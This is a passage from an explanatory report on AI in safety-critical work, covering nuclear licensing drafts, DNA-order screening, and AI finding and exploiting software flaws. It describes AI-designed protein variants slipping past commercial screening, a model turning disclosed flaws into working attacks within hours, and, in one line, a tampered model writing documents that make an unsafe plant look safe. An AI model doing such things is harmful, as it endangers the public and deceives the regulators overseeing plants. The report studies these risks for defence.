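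Such a check would often have missed Sun and colleagues' storms as well. They started some forecasts a day before the storm crossed the 988 hPa line, when its pressure was not new to the model. Those forecasts then stayed close to the familiar range, so a check on the outputs would have raised no alarm either. For forecasts that began when the storm was already strong, an alarm on tropical pressure would have worked, but a worldwide one would not, because storms outside the tropics often have pressures that low.

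Another method is to train several copies of a model and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This fails when the copies share a gap in the data and all fill it the same way. For Hurricane Lee, all 255 forecasts by the models trained without strong storms were wrong in the same direction, and Sun and colleagues say there was no warning of the error. Using models from different developers may not help much, since Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same records.

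Engineers can also check whether a prediction obeys a physical law. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the pull towards the low pressure at the centre roughly balances the forces from the circling wind and the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that the forecasts broke this rule within about 200 kilometres of the centre, but so did those of the model trained on all the data. An alarm based on the rule would therefore have gone off for fairly good forecasts as well as bad ones.

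Statistical methods can use a model's past errors to put a margin of error around each prediction. The margin is reliable as long as new cases resemble the old ones. The same assumption limits testing, and it fails in an unprecedented accident.

Where there is time, comparing an AI's results with a physics simulation is probably the best way to tell when the AI is unreliable. The physics model in Zhang and colleagues' study was much less affected by how far the weather went beyond the record, so a large gap between its forecast and an AI's would be a good reason to distrust the AI. Reactor designers can wait days for such a comparison on their most worrying cases, but a tokamak's operators have only milliseconds, so PACMAN relies on fixed safety limits that apply whatever its models output. Such limits have to be part of the training too, because a fixed minimum on heating power left the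 most cautious controller on DIII-D unable to act on a correct warning.

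## AI-written safety documents in nuclear reactor licensing

Once engineers have worked out how a reactor would behave in an accident, they have to persuade a regulator that the plant is safe, which in the United States means the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The documents are long. When the Diablo Canyon plant in California renewed its licence to run until 2030, the renewal came to 3,000 pages, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The US Department of Energy and several companies want language models to write much of this text. The government is also changing the licensing rules, so the value of these tools depends partly on how well the NRC can still review what they produce.

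### What an application has to show

An applicant must give the NRC "reasonable assurance of adequate protection to public health and safety". According to Guerra and Khlaaf, NRC staff ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and how well the plant has to perform. The applicant answers mainly in a safety analysis report, which covers the accidents the plant must withstand, the probabilities of longer chains of failures, and the measures that control each hazard.

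Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* outlines the traditional licensing route, in which a company first gets a construction permit and later an operating licence. TerraPower applied for a construction permit for a reactor at Kemmerer in Wyoming. The NRC reviewed the preliminary safety analysis report and the effects on the environment at the same time. In the safety review, the staff compared the report with regulations and technical standards and sent the company questions, which it was still answering in September 2024.

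The NRC seldom rejects applications, but in 2022 it rejected one from the reactor start-up Oklo because the company hadn't supplied enough information, even after repeated requests, audits and public meetings. A tool that reliably found gaps in applications before submission would save time for both applicants and the NRC.

### The Gordian demonstration

The best-documented test of such a tool is a demonstration that the Department of Energy (2026) announced on 26 March. The start-up Everstar used its AI tool, Gordian, to turn a preliminary safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas reactor into text of the kind the NRC expects. Engineers had already written the analysis for the department's own process for authorising test reactors. Microsoft and the Idaho and Argonne national laboratories also took part.

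Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) explains how the tool, Gordian, worked. It received three safety documents written by specialists, including the analysis of the generic reactor, and could search the NRC's public archive and the federal regulations. For each passage, Gordian retrieved the relevant parts of these sources, and a language model wrote text that cited them. Specialists had prepared instructions for every step, which told the model which regulations applied, to state only what it could cite, and how to check its own work.

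Gordian produced the 208-page chapter 5 of an application in about a day, a task the department says normally takes a team four to six weeks. It also listed required information that was missing from the source documents. A specialist then checked the draft for accuracy, omissions, consistency, grammar and structure, and found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that later revisions improve.

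The department, which ran the project, reported this verdict without a count of errors. The one weakness it named was that Gordian had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor's coolant normally leaves the core at 700 to 750°C and engineers have shown the plant to be safe up to 850°C. If the application gives 850°C as the top of the operating range, operators could run the reactor with no margin for a faulty thermometer. If it gives 750°C as the safety limit, the plant may shut down over harmless fluctuations. Either sentence would read well and cite a real document that contains the number. Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent a figure, but the model can still use a real figure wrongly.

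The department gave a number only for drafting time, and its four to six weeks is for a typical team, not a timed comparison on the same chapter. Checking the draft also takes time. At 15 minutes a page, one reviewer would need 52 hours for 208 pages, or six and a half working days, and the tool would still save weeks. If she had to trace every figure to its source and needed an hour a page, she would take 26 working days, about as long as a team takes to write the chapter. Chapters written by people need review too, so only the extra checking counts against the tool.

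The demonstration covered one chapter and used only open documents, so it did not show how the tool would handle a company's confidential designs in a secure system. No company submitted the text in a real application. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* lists the NRC among the partners, but the department's own announcement does not, and neither reports a formal NRC review of the draft. Engineers had already decided what could go wrong with the reactor and how to prevent it, so the result is good evidence that AI can convert a finished analysis from one format to another, but much weaker evidence that it could do the analysis.

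The department also cites a study by its National Reactor Innovation Center, which found that AI could cut both document writing and the regulator's review by as much as 50%. The department says repeated rounds of review and minor corrections can make licensing take years. A faster first draft shortens that process only if it also needs fewer rounds, and nobody has measured whether AI-written drafts do.

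### What plants and the NRC already use

Most AI in American nuclear plants does simpler work, such as searching documents. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026), a Californian company, made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available across the North American fleet after a six-month pilot. It developed NIVA with three industry bodies, whose member plants can use it. Staff can ask questions in plain language and get answers with references to the source records, or search for similar incidents at other plants by meaning instead of keyword. Constellation Energy, which has 26 reactors, uses the tool.

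In October, IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 American reactors had been offered AI this year and that most had accepted, according to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*. Accepting a search tool can mean anything from opening a few trial accounts to using it daily, so the figure shows how quickly the tools have spread but not how much anyone relies on them. Another start-up, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 American partners.

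AI also sorts defect reports. Plants record every fault in a condition report, from a leaking pipe to a broken office chair, and experienced staff spend tens of hours deciding which ones are urgent. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and describes MIRACLE, a tool from the Idaho laboratory that automates part of the work. The sorting affects safety if nobody reads the reports that the software marks as minor. These could include a report that a relief valve had stuck open once, as one did at Three Mile Island.

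The tools are already used for more than documents. When Diablo Canyon began using Atomic Canyon's document search, Tamara Kneese of the non-profit Data & Society told The Markup (2025) that AI could help with such a narrow task, but she did not trust that its use would stop there. Fifteen months later, Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor readings with maintenance records to help engineers diagnose faults and decide which alarms matter. The company says the product is live at several plants and has sped up their response to alarms, but its announcement includes no figures, such as how often the software dismisses a real fault. Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant later this year.

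Kneese was therefore right that the uses would expand. But these tools still advise people, and Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making decisions about running plants for a very long time. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) also quotes him saying AI should help workers do more and never replace them.

TerraPower uses AI earlier in the process. Cowboy State Daily reports that Gates, on a tour of the Kemmerer site in October, said the company uses it to check its plans and designs and to handle paperwork such as NRC permits. The AI has no safety role here as long as the engineers check their own work as carefully as they would without it.

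The NRC has been more cautious than the industry. According to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), the agency's official list of AI uses had four entries while some departments had hundreds, and most of its projects were still pilots in March. Its main tool, SimplifAI, is a chatbot based on an OpenAI model that answers staff questions from NRC documents. The agency has also compared models from OpenAI and Google, but only on public data.

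FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* covers a September workshop where Caroline Carusone, chief AI officer of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said the agency was exploring AI in licensing, rulemaking and inspections. She wants employees to know how to validate an AI's answer and when human judgement must prevail. When companies use AI in their applications, she said, the NRC has to understand what the AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail, but doesn't need to decide whether AI is good or bad. The agency is still working out whether its rules have to change for such applications.

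### Plans for plants with little human intervention

The Energy Department's longer-term plans go well beyond drafting documents. At an IAEA symposium in Vienna in December 2025, Rian Bahran, the department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, showed a slide with an estimate that future AI-controlled plants would need less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations", according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. He also described software that would explore reactor designs and analyse how they might fail with minimal human intervention, but still with people in the loop.

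In January 2026, the Idaho laboratory's director, John Wagner, told Congress about Prometheus, a project in which AI would design, analyse, manufacture and operate a reactor. The safety analysis would be autonomous, according to Power Magazine. Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026) describes the same project as using "human-in-the-loop" workflows. Both descriptions can be true, because someone who approves each finished stage is in the loop but intervenes very little. That person supervises the work much less closely than a specialist who reads a draft chapter page by page.

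A reactor at steady power needs few adjustments, so the low share of human actions in the 5% figure could be harmless in normal operation. The concern is whether people who rarely act can take over in an emergency. Guerra, who attended the talk, told 404 Media she feared that small AI mistakes could cascade into serious accidents, or that people could lose the know-how to respond. Khlaaf read the slides as a concerted move away from human control, which she said was unheard of in other safety-critical fields.

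### The case against AI drafting

Guerra and Khlaaf published their case against AI-written licensing documents a month before the talk. They start from the principle that the people responsible for a risk should understand and control it. Britain's nuclear regulator explicitly requires operators to demonstrate their understanding through a systematic safety assessment, and the documents record the reasoning.

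An engineer who writes the chapter on loss-of-coolant accidents must decide which pump failures to consider. She may notice that two colleagues have assumed different temperatures, and find out why. If a model writes the chapter, she can get the same text without having done any of this. Guerra and Khlaaf point to a Microsoft proposal in which an example user asks a model to describe a diagram from a plant's licence renewal. They argue that anyone who needed to ask would be unqualified to work on the application.

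They also argue that very small mistakes in a licensing document can have catastrophic consequences, and that a model can write convincing text with subtle errors or omissions. They cite a 2025 NASA review that found no substantiated evidence that language models can write the arguments in a safety case properly, and no study of how automating this work affects the people who supervise it. They think checking such text carefully enough would probably take longer than writing it without AI, citing an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower.

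Some of this evidence is dated. The programming experiment used tools from early 2025. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test on which GPT-4o answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, but it answered from memory, whereas Gordian works from documents. The gap NASA found is more serious, and one specialist's opinion of one chapter isn't enough to fill it.

Guerra and Khlaaf also worry about security. License applications contain sensitive designs, and an AI company that receives them could leak information useful for making nuclear weapons. An attacker could also tamper with a model so that its documents make an unsafe plant look safe. The Gordian demonstration avoided the risk of leaks by using open documents, but the planned pilot with approved safety analyses will have to solve that problem.

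### The reply that experts still validate

The Energy Department says that experts design, AI speeds up the work, and experts validate it. In Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025), Stephen Streiffer, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, similarly says that people do the final validation, while AI helps both the builder and the regulator make sure that the safety analysis has no gaps.

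Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at the Idaho laboratory, uses AI every day and built the reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate TerraPower's reactor. He told Cowboy State Daily that AI drafts regulatory and safety documents in a fraction of the usual time, which leaves more time to develop and test the safety measures themselves. He said that AI can get an expert "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but that the expert has to examine the result and remains responsible for it.

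This is a good answer for the Gordian demonstration, because specialists had already done the thinking that Guerra and Khlaaf want to protect when they wrote the safety analysis. The AI mostly rearranged that analysis for another agency. But the department also envisions using the same approach to generate preliminary safety analyses. If AI writes the first analysis too, the engineers may never do that thinking, and the objection applies in full.

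Harter's estimate is an impression from his own work, and nobody has measured it. If it held for a 208-page chapter, between 21 and 62 pages' worth of work would remain, and the expert wouldn't know in advance where it was. The expert could probably find it, because they learned the subject before they had the tool. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, who leads the Wyoming project on nuclear fuel, said she would not want students to use AI while they are still learning, because she wants them to learn what the process looks like. Junior engineers learn partly by drafting, so a company that hands the drafting to AI will need another way to train the experts who validate its drafts.

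### Deadlines, staff losses and new rules

The department's reply also depends on the NRC, whose reviewers are the last to check for mistakes before a plant gets its licence. The government has changed the agency's position considerably since early 2025.

| Date | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | An executive order puts the rulemaking of independent agencies, including the NRC, under White House oversight | In force |
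| May 2025 | Executive Order 14300 sets a limit of 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and orders a revision of the NRC's rules | In force, with the revision under way |
| July 2026 | The NRC proposes a 553-page rewrite of its reactor licensing rules | Proposed, with a final rule due around the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| July 2026 | The NRC proposes to drop the duty to keep radiation doses as low as is reasonably achievable | Proposed |
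| October 2026 | Applicants may reuse analysis and test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects | Final |

Guerra and Khlaaf see a regulator losing its independence just as applicants are looking for shortcuts. They note that the 18-month limit applies to all reactors, even designs with no safety record. The deadline also encourages the use of AI. Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025) cites the deadline when introducing the national laboratories' AI projects.

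The NRC has fewer people for this work. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, an unusually large number of staff have left, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. Experienced reviewers are the most likely to notice when a fluently written chapter presents an operating range as a safety limit.

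Critics say the pressure already affects decisions. In December 2025, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* that the staff could only have finished the Kemmerer review so quickly by ignoring serious safety issues or deferring them to the operating licence stage, when it may be too late to correct them. Deferring some questions is normal in a two-step process, because the first step concerns a preliminary design, but Lyman argues that the staff deferred too many.

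The October rule has attracted similar criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, Oregon's energy department and a New York state energy authority, among others. Opponents feared that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data may be classified. They were also concerned that military and demonstration projects accept different risks. The NRC answered that applicants must still meet every existing requirement and that the rule does not allow it to skip an independent review. It also added a passage to the rule confirming that safety standards stay the same.

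Reusing measurements makes sense, since a temperature recorded in a test reactor is equally valid whichever agency paid for the test, but reusing analysis is riskier because it includes judgements about which accidents are worth considering. In the standard for its own authorisation process, the Department of Energy says it aims for the "minimum requirements necessary" for safe and secure operation and intends the process to lead to an NRC licence. When the reactor company Radiant (2025) submitted its safety analysis in November 2025, the department had 45 days to approve it. Under an agreement between the two agencies, the NRC will focus its review of a reactor the department has approved on new risks, such as those from design changes.

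AI drafting would fit easily into this sequence, but it could also carry errors from one agency's review to the next. Suppose engineers overlook a failure in the analysis they send to the department, and nobody notices in 45 days. A tool like Gordian could copy the omission into the NRC application, with correct citations for everything around it. The NRC's reviewers would then have less reason to look there, because another agency had already approved that part. A tool that flagged the gap, as Gordian did with missing information, would be especially useful here. But a tool can most easily flag missing information that the NRC requires, and those requirements may not cover an unforeseen failure.

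Frequent rule changes can also lead an AI tool to rely on outdated documents. A tool that searches the NRC's archive will find decades of documents based on the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. If the agency drops that duty, the tool will have to identify which of its sources no longer apply.

### Evidence that would decide the dispute

The most useful evidence would be the rate of errors that remain in applications after people have reviewed them. Two teams could write the same chapters from the same safety analysis, one of them with AI, and finish their usual checks. Specialists who don't know which team wrote which version would then count the errors that matter for safety. Counting errors after the checks would address the actual dispute, because both sides accept that AI makes mistakes in drafts but disagree about whether experts remove them.

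The test would have to be fairly large. If 1% of the technical statements in the human version were wrong and 2% in the AI version, reviewers would need to examine about 2,300 statements from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to record the total hours each team spent, including corrections, to find out whether careful checking uses up the time that AI saves.

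The NRC could collect evidence more easily if applicants declared which chapters AI had drafted. It could then compare how many questions its staff ask about those chapters and about the rest. But a smaller staff with a deadline will probably ask fewer questions about everything, so a drop in questions could mean better applications or weaker reviews. To tell the two apart, the agency could give its reviewers trial documents containing known errors and record how many they find.

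Guerra and Khlaaf's argument about understanding needs a different test, because an application without errors could still come from engineers who don't know their plant. An examiner could ask the applicant's engineers to explain, without consulting their documents, what would happen if a particular pump and valve failed together. If teams that drafted with AI answered as well as teams that drafted without it, the strongest objection to AI drafting would be much weaker.

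The department's next steps would provide only part of this. It is developing a method for assigning a confidence grade to Gordian's performance, and plans a reviewing agent that will compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance. The agent could confirm that a chapter covers the topics in the guidance, but not that the engineers understand the plant. The planned pilot could provide more, because willing participants would supply safety analyses that have already been approved, but the department would need to publish the errors that specialists found in the AI-written drafts and the hours they spent correcting them.

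## Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

Reactor licensing deals mostly with accidents. Organisms and software are also dangerous because some people want to use them to do harm, and those people can use AI too. If AI helps them more than it helps their potential victims, an AI built for safety work can leave people less safe. Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders.

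### Why the balance can change as AI improves

Researchers measure the offense-defense balance in different ways. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) takes its definition from international relations, where the balance means how easy attacking is compared with defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can also refer to how much damage attacks do or how strongly each side is tempted to attack first. Two experts can therefore disagree about the balance only because they are measuring different things.

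Defenders of a computer system can search it for flaws before anyone else sees it, and a single repair protects everyone who installs it. These advantages help make up for having to close every serious flaw when an attacker needs only one. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued that publishing a program's code therefore helps defenders more than hackers. An army gets no similar benefit from publishing a map of its minefields.

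Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), whose work *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies to AI, found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers while total investment is low and defenders once it is high. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and both sides have equally good tools that find any given flaw with probability *q*, independently of each other. Defenders repair a share *r* of the flaws they find before anyone attacks. The number of flaws that an attacker has found and can still use is then, on average,

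100 × q × (1 − r × q)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair half | Defenders repair one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| 95% | 5 | 50 | 86 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help defenders after that. If defenders repair half or less of what they find, better tools always help attackers. The speed of repair can therefore matter as much as the quality of the AI. Defenders can also do better than the table shows if they get the tools first.

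Some technologies may never reach the point where defenders gain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that still can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

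### Screening orders for DNA

Many companies that make DNA for laboratories use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and they examine any match before filling the order. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a key choke point because it is where a computer design becomes physical material.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, tested whether AI could weaken such screening. They used protein-design tools to produce variants of known dangerous proteins, more than 75,000 according to heise online's *Study*, and ran them through four commercial screening systems. The screening software missed thousands of them.

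The team worked with the companies on a fix before publishing. GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The variants existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would work as real proteins, and some of the missed 3% may be harmless.

The team gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation that checks who applicants are and why they want the material before releasing any of it. Other researchers can therefore examine the work, though less easily than if the team had published everything openly.

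This is a good example of defenders using their chance to search first, because they found and repaired the weakness before making it public. A 97% detection rate also protects better than it may seem to, because one flagged order can draw attention to a customer before another order gets through, if someone follows up.

But the repair concerns proteins related to known threats. One expert who commented for the Science Media Centre said that predicting which newly designed proteins would be dangerous is a significant future challenge. Software can't do this by looking for resemblance, since a wholly new protein may not resemble any known threat. Screening also works only at companies that do it. IDT, a DNA supplier, relays the recommendation that governments give companies incentives to follow good screening practice and that they fund research on better methods.

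### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

A customer who gets past the screening still has to do difficult laboratory work, which has always kept most people from misusing biology. Language models do well on written biology tests, so they might help a beginner do this work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

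In one trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone over eight weeks on five tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks used a dangerous virus. All the participants could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

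| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the easiest core task, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Core-task success that the researchers had assumed | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core-task success that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |

The models gave no detectable advantage on the main measure, and far fewer people in both groups succeeded than expected. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People learn many laboratory skills by watching someone else, which may explain why written advice helped less than the models' test scores suggested.

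The AI group did make smaller gains, doing better on four of the five tasks, usually reaching later steps, and succeeding at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that newer models could do. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot did not turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists in the summer of 2025. It does not show how much a chatbot would help trained biologists,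 who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

Data on how much AI helps defenders is much better for software. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year DARPA contest, teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew what the systems should find.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the August 2025 final, in which seven systems searched 54 million lines of code containing 63 planted flaws. They found 54 of the flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and repaired 25%.

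The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced repairs for 11 of them. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The contest did not show whether busy programmers would accept the repairs. All seven teams agreed to release their systems for anyone to use. Attackers could use them to find flaws but would have no use for the repairs.

Installing a repair takes much longer than writing it. *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites a US health research official who said health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch their software. Even if AI cut the 45 minutes it takes to write a repair to zero, a hospital would still be exposed for almost as long.

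### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to give defenders more time. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, explained that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

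The partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Two months earlier, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported 22 from two weeks' work with an older Claude model. These counts come from the companies involved, but Mozilla's fixes suggest that the flaws it counted were real.

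Anthropic has widened access in stages. In June, it announced access for about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August, it made a successor model available through its scanning tool and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Anthropic says security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access since October.

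A head start of this kind lasts only until someone else releases an equally capable model, which Anthropic expected to happen soon. Before then, defenders have to both find flaws and repair them.

### Whether repairs kept up with discoveries

Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source programs, and it publishes the results on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, recorded the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

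| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the programs' maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers have repaired | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of repaired flaws doubled in just over five months, but the backlog tripled. The backlog probably looks larger than it is, because 3,225 of the reports reached maintainers without an independent check and may include false alarms, and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic has also confirmed many flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

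Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reads the same data more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, just 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to Garrity's use of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. The dashboard's count rose by about 200 in two months, from the 421 noted in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) to 629. That is still slow. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

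Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that the restricted release worked by letting defenders learn of the flaws first.

Repairs are slow mainly because people have to do them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and each report takes time to reproduce and assess. Some maintainers asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code move much faster. They used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

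In October, Anthropic began offering open-source maintainers a free scanner that sends them reports no human has checked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test in which security testers reviewed 97 findings that the scanner rated serious. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known, and one wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

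Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had a worse experience. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck tallied, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine still awaited a verdict. Definitions may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's reviewers count a bug as valid even if the maintainer won't fix it, for instance because nobody outside could reach the faulty code. The models also overrate severity. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. As with hazards in cars, such errors use up the time of the people who handle the serious cases.

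### From a repair to the people who need it

A maintainer's fix protects users only once they install it. Other projects may have copied the faulty code, and each has to update its own version. Organisations then test the update, since a fix can break something else. Tuskira, a security vendor quoted in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), estimates that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and an installed fix. Tuskira built this estimate from the separate steps, and nobody has measured the delay directly.

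In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi discusses flaws that programmers have fixed in a project's main code but not in the version people use. Searching for these missing fixes used to be very hard and is now easy, presumably for attackers as well.

A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. If an attacker needs a day to build an attack and a hospital needs 491 days to install the repair, publishing the repair exposes the hospital for more than a year.

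Keeping flaws secret for longer isn't safe either, because somebody else may find them. Garrity noticed 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will shorten the usual deadline for making a flaw public from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The company will generally wait another 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details. If Tuskira is right, many users will still be exposed by then.

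### Biology and software compared

The two fields differ in how quickly defenders can fix a weakness, whether anyone can control access to the dangerous capability, and how many people have to act.

| | Biology | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of repair | Companies can update screening software, but protecting people against a new organism needs tests, treatments or vaccines | AI can write a repair in under an hour, but users may take months to install it |
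| Control over access | An attacker needs physical materials and a laboratory, and companies can refuse an order | An attacker needs only a computer and a capable model, and can study open-source code freely |
| Who must act | Every company that sells DNA, with governments to encourage them | The maintainers of hundreds of projects, then everyone who runs the software |

The best case that AI favours defenders is in software. Existing code contains a limited number of flaws, and repairing one protects everyone who updates. As programmers begin to search new code for flaws before releasing it, attackers will find fewer to exploit. Mozilla shows what defenders can do when one organisation controls both the code and the updates. In biology, the evidence for this view is that the screening companies closed most of a gap before anyone was known to have exploited it, and that AI gave novices little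 measurable help in the laboratory.

In software, the argument that AI helps attackers more rests on timing. Attackers can adopt new tools without waiting for approval, while organizations that never update their systems don't benefit from fixes. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, warned in a memo quoted in IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) that attackers would gain disproportionately because current patching was not built for the pace of AI. In biology, a single successful attack could be catastrophic, human bodies can't be patched like software, and the trial with reassuring results tested beginners using models that are now out of date.

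The evidence fits both arguments if they apply to different periods and different people. In software, AI probably helps organisations that can repair their own systems quickly, and for now it leaves those that can't more exposed to attack. More organisations should be able to make quick repairs as tools improve, so there is a fairly strong case that AI favours defenders in the long run. There is no similar reason for optimism in biology because, as with the city's pathogen monitor, better AI does little to speed up the physical side of a response. Restricting dangerous capabilities and checking orders therefore matter more in biology, and will matter for longer.

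Defenders can also rely less on repairs. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for code that was needlessly exposed to strangers. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, let anyone who connected reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before proving who they were. Its developers have since reduced the amount of code that strangers can reach by about 20%. This protects against every flaw in the code they closed off, including those nobody has found. Machine-checked proofs could do the same for small, critical programs. A hospital that takes 491 days to install a patch would benefit most from measures like these, because it has to adopt them only once.

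## Do people still catch the mistakes when AI assists them?

Most plans for using AI in safety work rely on a person to catch its mistakes, such as an engineer who checks a draft or an operator who can take over the controls. This protects people only if that person still notices errors after months of seeing the AI get things right. Psychologists worried about this problem decades before current AI. The best evidence now comes from medicine, because hospitals can count the cancers that doctors find and miss.

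### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. Designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they can only automate what they understand. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch a system that nearly always works and take over when it fails.

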